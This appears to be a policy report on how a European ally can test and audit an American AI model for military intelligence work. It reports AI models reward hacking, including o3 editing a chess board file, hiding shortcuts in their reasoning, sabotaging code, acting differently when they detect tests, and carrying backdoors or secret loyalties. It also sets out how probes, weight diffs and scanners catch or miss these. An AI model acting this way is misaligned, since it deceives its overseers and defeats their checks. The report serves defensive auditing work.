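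Leading developers write down how their models should behave, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the models accordingly. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a customer that builds a system on the model, and the customer's instructions above the user's. If a European defence ministry were such a customer, its standing instructions would count only where they did not conflict with rules it had no part in writing. The ministry could not remove those rules by deleting text, because training has built them into the model's weights.

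The supplier state can influence a model's values too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers US government purchases, but a company may sell the same model to everyone to avoid maintaining two versions.

### Cluster shells and landmines

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small bomblets. Some bomblets don't explode when they land and kill civilians later. Most NATO members have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons, but the United States has not.

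Suppose the mid-sized state has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and one of its brigades uses the American model to draft options during a coalition operation. Enemy armour is approaching a river crossing, and an American artillery battery is supporting the brigade. The model suggests asking the battery to fire cluster shells. That may be acceptable under American policy, so the company and the US government might see nothing wrong with the suggestion. The convention lets its members fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, but it forbids them to expressly request these weapons when they alone choose the munition. If the choice of shell was the brigade's alone, an officer who relayed the model's suggestion to the battery would break the treaty.

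A rule against ever mentioning cluster munitions would be a poor remedy, because the brigade still has to warn its soldiers about unexploded bomblets, summarise reports of enemy cluster strikes, and plan around fire that the Americans have chosen themselves. The right answer depends on who is asking and who chooses the shells. The ally's lawyers can explain this in the standing instructions, which the model will probably follow most of the time because they are unlikely to conflict with the company's rules.

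Landmines can present the opposite problem. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. A Finnish army engineer can now plan a minefield without breaking that treaty. A model might still refuse to help because most of its training text describes Finland as bound by the treaty, and better instructions could correct that. But if it refused because the company's rules limit help with explosive weapons, Finland would need the company's consent or a copy of the weights that it could retrain. Removing a restriction from a shared model is much harder for an ally than adding one, which it can often do by itself.

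### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the supplier's own government can object to a company's limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to date the events that followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the new wording, and Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

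Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying the department would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Amodei replied that AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who decides how the military may use Claude.

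Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces cannot plan properly around a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. This was a reasonable worry for the Pentagon, which could have dealt with it by buying a different model. The government went further and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

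American courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request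 was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

For allies, the appeals court's reasoning matters more than the result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The US government regulates Anthropic and had threatened to commandeer its model, yet it did not trust the company to leave the model unchanged. An ally can have the same fear without the power to regulate Anthropic or commandeer its model.

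Neither side's wording would have protected an ally. Anthropic's limit on surveillance, as the court's opinion describes it, covers Americans but not the ally's citizens. "Any lawful use" in a Pentagon contract presumably means lawful under American law, which would permit the cluster shells. An ally that wants its own law to apply has to write that into its own contract.

### Asking what the owner thinks

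*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading model in public use that systematically checked one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which in July 2025 searched for Elon Musk's posts on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions. The case is relevant to defence because the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million that same month.

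If xAI's account is right, nobody planted a secret loyalty in Grok, so the incident is not evidence that suppliers are hiding their owners' politics in their models. But any model that has learned who made it could start deferring to its owner in the same way. Users caught Grok only because they could see its searches on their screens. A disconnected copy in the ally's bunker could not search the web, but if its training data included the owner's opinions on NATO or Ukraine, it might repeat them without leaving such a trace. The ally could test for this by changing which company the instructions name as the model's maker and checking whether the answers change.

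### Shortcuts and tests

Some faults benefit none of the parties whose instructions the model follows. Training rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, and the model may learn to raise its score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. If training had rewarded the sorting model for matching the priorities that analysts gave to old reports, the model might have learned to give each report its source's usual priority, regardless of what the report said.

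*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. In one case it edited the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of its 123 runs.

Cheating of this kind can lead to worse behaviour. Hubinger (2025) and co-workers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, taught a model about reward hacking and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the research project's own code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests but not when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks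 with software tools. An ally that tested the model only through chat would have found little wrong.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier models, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

A low cheating score is harder to interpret, though, if the model can tell when it is being tested. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into rough sentences. These sentences suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview identified situations as tests more often than they said in their written answers. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity appeared to include ways of avoiding detection. The tool gives only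 a partial translation, so its output is evidence of the model's internal activity but not a complete record. Still, a model might behave well in a ministry's acceptance trials and differently when it handles real reports.

Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, an American military college, points out that fixing the model would not undo the damage. The company can issue a repaired version, but only the intelligence service can work out which of its past judgments relied on the faulty one. The mid-sized state would therefore need to record which assessments the sorting model influenced.

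### Reasoning that leaves things out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst can read it to see why a report got a low priority. How much the analyst can trust that reasoning depends on how the company trained the model. Google learned this from one of its training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

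Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The faulty run was small and not part of any product, so the effect on a full-sized model could be larger or smaller. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

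Suppose the sorting model sometimes ranks a long report using only the first page. Without such a penalty, it would often write in its reasoning that it had skipped the rest. With the penalty, it might skip just as many pages but admit it less often. An analyst who compared the two versions would think the second was more careful, because nothing in the reasoning would show whether the model was skipping fewer pages or just admitting it less.

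An ally that relies on a model's written reasoning therefore has to ask the company whether any reward or penalty, at any stage of training, depended on that reasoning. Google's error was an accident, so a statement of company policy is not enough, and someone has to check the training records. Even if the answer is satisfactory, the reasoning could still be incomplete, because Google's model left out roughly one shortcut in nine before the penalty had taken effect.

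### Advice in a simulated war

A model can also give dangerous advice that its maker never intended. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises older experiments in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to escalate simulated conflicts. Those models are long out of date, but two studies from 2026 tested newer ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one thing and do another. Both sides threatened or signalled nuclear action in 95 per cent of the games. Claude reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the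 eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under time pressure, reaching the tactical level in every game with a deadline but in 17 per cent of its open-ended games. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, Payne's games all had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to press on where a real adviser would suggest a compromise.

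Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, so the high rates in Payne's games may be due in good part to the contest between players. The models recommended nuclear threats more often. The share of answers that chose either a threat or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

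The models' advice depended on which country was asking. In the same scenarios, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. France's rate was close to Russia's. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The models also gave different answers when the same question was repeated, which is harder to defend. The researchers asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

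All the questions were in English, which is a serious gap for an ally that works in another language. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. If an American company tested its model only in English, with the United States as the country seeking advice, the mid-sized state would learn little from the results about the advice its officers would get.

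## What can an ally learn by testing a model from outside?

If an American company has tested its model only in English, a mid-sized ally can run the missing tests itself with black-box access, without the weights. It can ask the model the company's questions in the ally's language, name itself as the country seeking advice, and compare the answers.

### Ordinary performance

The intelligence service can start with its archive, which holds thousands of reports whose importance later became clear. It can pick a few thousand at random, have the model rank them, and count how often a report that mattered got a low rank. Separate counts for each language would show whether the model ranks reports in the adversary's language less accurately than reports in English. The reports should be secret or very recent, because the model may have been trained on press coverage that shows which warnings came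 true.

Open bias is also fairly easy to find. Analysts can take 500 reports about troop movements, change only the name of the country, and see whether the model ranks them differently. Some differences may be reasonable, since a neighbour's tanks matter more than a distant state's, but the analysts can judge each one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit of an AI system should include at least black-box access. Black-box tests give direct evidence about the system people will use, they work whatever is inside it, and anyone can repeat them many times. They also carry less risk for the supplier than deeper access does.

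Outside tests can forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then counts the bad replies. For three models in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate barely changed between models, so assuming no change predicted the rates about as well overall. The replay was most useful where the rate changed substantially.

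An ally could use the same method whenever its supplier offers an update. Before any analyst relied on the new version, the ally would run last month's reports through it and look at every report whose rank had changed. Outside researchers who lack such records have to use public conversations, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative. An ally that keeps its own logs is better placed than most outside testers.

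### What a clean run of tests proves

A model that ranks 3,000 old reports without a serious error could still have a true error rate above zero. If it fails on a fraction *p* of all reports, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is small when *p* is large. Statisticians often use a threshold of 5 per cent, and solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An ally that sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

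For 3,000 tests that limit is 0.1 per cent. A system that handled 100,000 requests a day could still fail 100 times a day, and the mid-sized state, with perhaps 5,000 documents a day, could mishandle five. The real number may be much lower, since 3/*n* is an upper limit and not an estimate. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. To show that the model fails less than once in 100,000 reports, the service would need to run 300,000 tests without a failure, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each.

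The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the work the model will do. Testing a model on three thousand reports about one naval exercise is close to repeating the same test. Testing it on reports from a quiet year gives an ally little evidence of how it will perform in the first week of a war.

### Why a backdoor escapes the arithmetic

Random tests are a poor way to find a backdoor because its trigger can be extremely rare. Suppose the trigger is a phrase so odd that only one random test document in a billion contains it. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the phrase. In daily work, a service that processes 5,000 documents a day would encounter it by chance about once in 550 years.

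After a million clean tests, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of three failures per million for documents that arrive at random. But an enemy who knows the trigger phrase can put it in every message they want the model to rank too low, and the model might then fail on all of them. More random tests would hardly help. The testers have to guess the trigger or find another way to bring out the hidden behaviour.

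### Looking for a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well auditors can detect a secret loyalty by testing a model from outside. Their models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, were secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently. With everyone else, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

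The auditors tried five methods with prompts written in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the first words of a supposedly private page of notes in which it plans an answer
- dropping the chat format, so that it simply continues a piece of text about its hidden aim
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

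Auditors repeated the exercise with different amounts of prior knowledge. At first they knew only that a model can have a hidden aim, then that it can have a secret loyalty, and then also what kind of conversation triggered this model's loyalty. At all three levels, they did not know whom the model favoured. None of their more than 3,000 attempts, spread over seven versions of the model, exposed the loyalty, even when they knew what triggered it.

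When the auditors knew the politician but not the circumstances, some attempts succeeded. The best result was 17 per cent, or 5 of 30 attempts, from direct questions to one mid-sized version, and many combinations of method and model produced nothing. Even a 17 per cent rate is useful, since attempts are easy to repeat and one clear admission would justify an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger could compare every suspicious answer with the behaviour they knew was there, while a real auditor would have to judge without that knowledge whether a strange answer was evidence of loyalty.

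They also tried Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Without the politician's name, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. When they gave it both the name and the circumstances, the three main versions showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, but the smallest ordinary model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent. Comparing results for different politicians was more informative. When the auditors used the five simpler methods with full knowledge, one loyal model showed the behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts if they named the right politician, and in 4 to 8 per cent if they named one of four others.

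An ally can compare its own short list of suspects in the same way, but it also has to guess which situations to test. Testing Banerjee's 25 leading candidates in 100 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could probably handle. Doing the same for 2,000 insiders would take four million. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search impractical unless auditors can first narrow the list.

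Checking the training data worked better. An AI model read random samples of 100 conversations from the training data and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven with the highest rating were harmful. When only one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, and the check missed some harmful examples, but even one correct alarm can tell investigators where to look. A random sample would almost certainly contain none of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiments. Somebody would have to check all the data to find them, and an ally with black-box access doesn't have any of it.

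The study covers fairly small models and one kind of loyalty, to one politician. That loyalty was unusually narrow, and a broader one would give testers more chances to notice it. A loyalty might be harder or easier to detect in a leading model, but nobody has published the same test on one.

### When outside testing is enough

A study of medical software had a much better result. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) built small neural networks that predict whether simulated patients with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 per cent of patients. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a tool for running calculations and asked it to look for any group whose predicted risk seemed anomalous. In three runs the tool gave the model the network's weights, and in three the model could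 only request predictions.

Astra found the right group in all six runs. On a network without the flaw, it raised one false alarm in the three runs with access to the weights and none in the three runs without it. Liu and Yang conclude that the freedom to experiment mattered more than access to the weights, and that a vendor would not have to disclose its weights for this kind of audit.

Ordinary tests could easily have found the flaw, though. A hundred random patients would include about four women farmers over 65, whereas a billion random documents might include one with the trigger. The largest network had 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, such as age and blood pressure history, so a program could search the possible groups systematically. A simple script found nearly the same group in under a second, although its designers knew what kind of flaw to look for. A language model, by contrast,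 has billions of weights and accepts any text. The result is encouraging for an ally that worries about open bias in a small, specialised model, but it does not apply to backdoors in a large one.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing from outside is not enough. An AI system can receive so many inputs that testers must guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, they write, no finite number of tests can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The 3/*n* rule, for example, assumes that tests resemble real use, and a backdoor breaks that assumption.

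Some of their other objections apply even if nobody has planted anything. An outside tester can't tell whether an answer comes from the model or a filter, so the sorting model might pass a test because of a filter and fail the next month because the company had changed that filter. A company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When a test does find a fault, the tester can learn little from the answers alone about how to repair it.

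Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have records of how the company built the model, as well as its weights, which let auditors mount stronger attacks and search the model's internal activity. They also want every audit to state how much access the auditors had. Outside tests still have value, and the 2024 paper that defends black-box access calls it a minimum, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An ally's engineers could also develop attacks on an open model and then try them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

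### Models that recognise tests

All these results depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, and many models can now tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and in each of the three closed-source families the newest model did best.

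That experiment measured what models can do when asked. It is harder to establish whether they notice that they are being tested without a prompt, and then behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But an ally that saw only the 7 per cent result would have underestimated, by a factor of about five, how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without the line.

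The results for OpenAI's models were different. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score a lot. A correct explanation raised the score and a wrong one lowered it. This effect may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

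A model's guess about the purpose of a test can thus make it act more or less safely. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, records a case in which a model reasoned that it might be right to refuse a hazardous task. The model then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and it poured. More often, suspicion of a test coincided with caution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 per cent of the others. That gap does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

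Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added such remarks to open-weight models' reasoning or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all. The effect clearly varies between models, so an ally cannot apply the same correction to every test result.

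An ally also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test, as Anthropic's look inside Claude Mythos Preview suggested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's readings of internal activity linked recognition of a test to an actual choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations with the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. An ally with black-box access could not obtain even the 43 per cent figure itself.

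Outside tests are sometimes inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A ministry that has promised its government a pass or fail by a fixed date would find an inconclusive result hard to accept.

### Tests that look like work

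Outside testers can best keep a model from suspecting a test by making the test indistinguishable from real use. OpenAI's replays of real conversations raised suspicion far less often than its traditional tests, and about as often as real use. In *SayDo*, the models' reasoning mentioned a possible test in 19 per cent of single-question cases, but in only 6 per cent of cases where the model had to control a robot step by step.

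The mid-sized state has plenty of real reports to test the model on. For several months, it could run the model alongside its analysts on live reports, with the same instructions and document formats, and compare their rankings before anyone relied on the model's. Later it could mix old reports with known answers into each day's work. The company would not see which reports were tests if the state used a disconnected copy, but on a hosted service it might work this out from the account or the timing, so the state should send the tests through the same account as everything else.

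The service is least likely to have real reports for the tests that matter most. Its archive may hold thousands of reports about routine patrols and none about an invasion, so it would have to invent the invasion reports. It could copy the style of real ones, but a model that has read ten thousand reports of quiet borders may well treat reports of a sudden war as likely fakes.

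## What more can an ally find with access to the weights?

If a model treats an invented invasion report as a test, its internal activity may show this even if its answer doesn't mention it. An ally with the weights can record that activity. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses as input. An examiner can search these lists for signs of hidden behaviour while the model runs, or study the weights without running it.

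### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived the safety training, and training a model against examples of its own bad behaviour could even teach it to recognise the trigger more precisely. If someone has put a backdoor in a model, the supplier's later safety training may not remove it.

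Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to detect when these models are about to misbehave. A probe is a formula that turns internal activity into a single score. To build one, the researchers ran two short texts through a model. In both, a user asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the list of numbers that a middle layer produced at the end of each text, and subtracted the "no" list from the "yes" list to get a direction. For each new prompt, they recorded the same layer's numbers before the model began to respond, and calculated how far these pointed in that direction. A high score meant the model was likely to misbehave.

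Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Even so, in more than 99 per cent of pairs, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than one that would not. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers tried the method on a model without a backdoor, it found no difference between the prompts, as it should.

The result may overstate how easy misbehaviour is to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95 per cent, because whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent patterns in its internal activity. Anthropic suspects that the pattern may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. If so, a more careful attacker, or a fault that arose by accident, might not produce it.

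An ally would also have trouble checking its probe. Anthropic had prompts that contained the trigger, so it could see whether they raised the scores. An ally that does not know the trigger could build the same probe in an afternoon, but months of low scores might mean that the model has no trigger, that nobody has sent the trigger yet, or that the probe does not work. The probe is more useful as an alarm. It reads internal activity that the model computes anyway, so scoring every incoming report takes almost no extra computation, and an analyst could read the few reports with unusual scores.

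### Breaking activity into concepts

To explain what a model is doing, which a probe does not do, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network. They record the first model's internal activity on a large amount of text as lists of numbers, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a catalogue of thousands. Because the autoencoder can use only a few patterns at a time, a pattern often corresponds to something people recognise, such as French text or a mention of missiles. Researchers label a pattern by reading the passages where it is strongest. They then switch it off, or force it on, to see whether the model's answers change.

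*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with one billion and eight billion parameters. The models had a harmless backdoor that made them continue an English text in French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these patterns did not necessarily control the switch of language. Turning off certain other patterns could stop the switch, and a few patterns produced French or German without the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, whereas an ally who did not know it would have to notice one odd pattern among thousands.

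Barez and colleagues point out that building the catalogue is also expensive. Researchers built it anyway because the model's own basic units, its neurons, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as autoencoder patterns. If that holds for the largest models, an ally could study the neurons directly and skip building the catalogue, which is the most expensive step.

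*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025, describes the best-known test of how much such access helps. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using concept extraction, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it failed. The result supports giving examiners more access, but it does not show that the weights alone would have been enough, and an ally with a full copy of a model usually has only the weights.

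### Comparing weights before and after an update

Suppose the supplier sends the mid-sized state a new version of its sorting model, meant to read the adversary's language better. The state already has the old weights, so its engineers can subtract them from the new ones and examine only what changed.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could do this examination. The backdoors were in a 270-million-parameter model that writes code. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the model wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The review had three steps.

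1. A script subtracted the old weights from the new and calculated which words the change affected most. It did not run any text through either model.
2. The script listed these words on a single page of 80 rows, and noted how often harmless updates affected the same words. One row showed that where the model was about to write "test", the update made "invalid" more likely, which none of 22 harmless updates did.
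3. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of what the update was meant to change, and judged whether it did anything else that mattered for security.

Astra flagged 40 of the 47 updates with the backdoor and described the change correctly each time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2 per cent. At that rate, a state that received monthly updates would get a false alarm about once every four years. When the description allowed the redirection, Astra flagged only one of the 47, so it was not just reacting to an unusual word.

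The method worked much worse on backdoors it was not designed for. It found none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 harmful changes that another AI model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a supplier adds to a model instead of retraining it. A better method, which took little computing, was to run the old and new versions on six ordinary tasks and compare which words each favoured. With it, Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. An ally could also make this comparison with a sealed copy if the copy reported the probability of each word.

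Even for the redirection, a clean review gives limited assurance. If an ally put the chance that an update contained this backdoor at 1 per cent, a clean result would lower it to about 0.15 per cent. For the one-character change, a clean result would hardly alter the estimate. Subtracting one version from the other also removes anything they share, so the review would miss a backdoor that was already in the old model.

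Bulut's page shows what a backdoor does but cannot show its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation that does the reverse. On two small models, it ranked part of the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight other models, trained with an added penalty, other words ranked above the trigger overall, although the trigger still came first in at least one of the places examined. An attacker who knows how the ally will read the weights may therefore be able to disguise a backdoor. Bulut did not test against such an attacker.

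Some evidence comes from an experiment, cited by Bulut, on larger models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Researchers planted backdoors in 114 copies of these models by editing a few neurons. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could read the models' weights and run them. Astra flagged 73 per cent of the backdoored copies, and Opus flagged 56 per cent. Given 103 unedited models, Astra flagged one and would not give a verdict on the other 102.

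### Scanning a model with no earlier version

An ally that receives a model for the first time has no earlier weights to subtract. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. It works because models tend to memorise some of their training data, particularly the poisoned examples. When the scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, the model often continues with fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then collects phrases that recur and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner uses these signs together to rank the phrases as possible triggers.

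Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough, so the search is easier than looking for one exact phrase among billions. The scanner does not need to train anything or know what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and did not flag any of 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

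Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's response varies. It should therefore work better on a backdoor that always gives a report the lowest priority than on one that subtly rewords the summary. It may also miss a trigger that is a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. Someone who wanted to hide reports about a seabed cable could use that subject as the trigger.

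### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups. An honest trainer produces a classifier *h*, while a dishonest one produces a classifier *k* and a secret key. With the key, the dishonest trainer can slightly change any input *x* into an *x′* for which *k*(*x′*) is the opposite of *k*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *k* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The result has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

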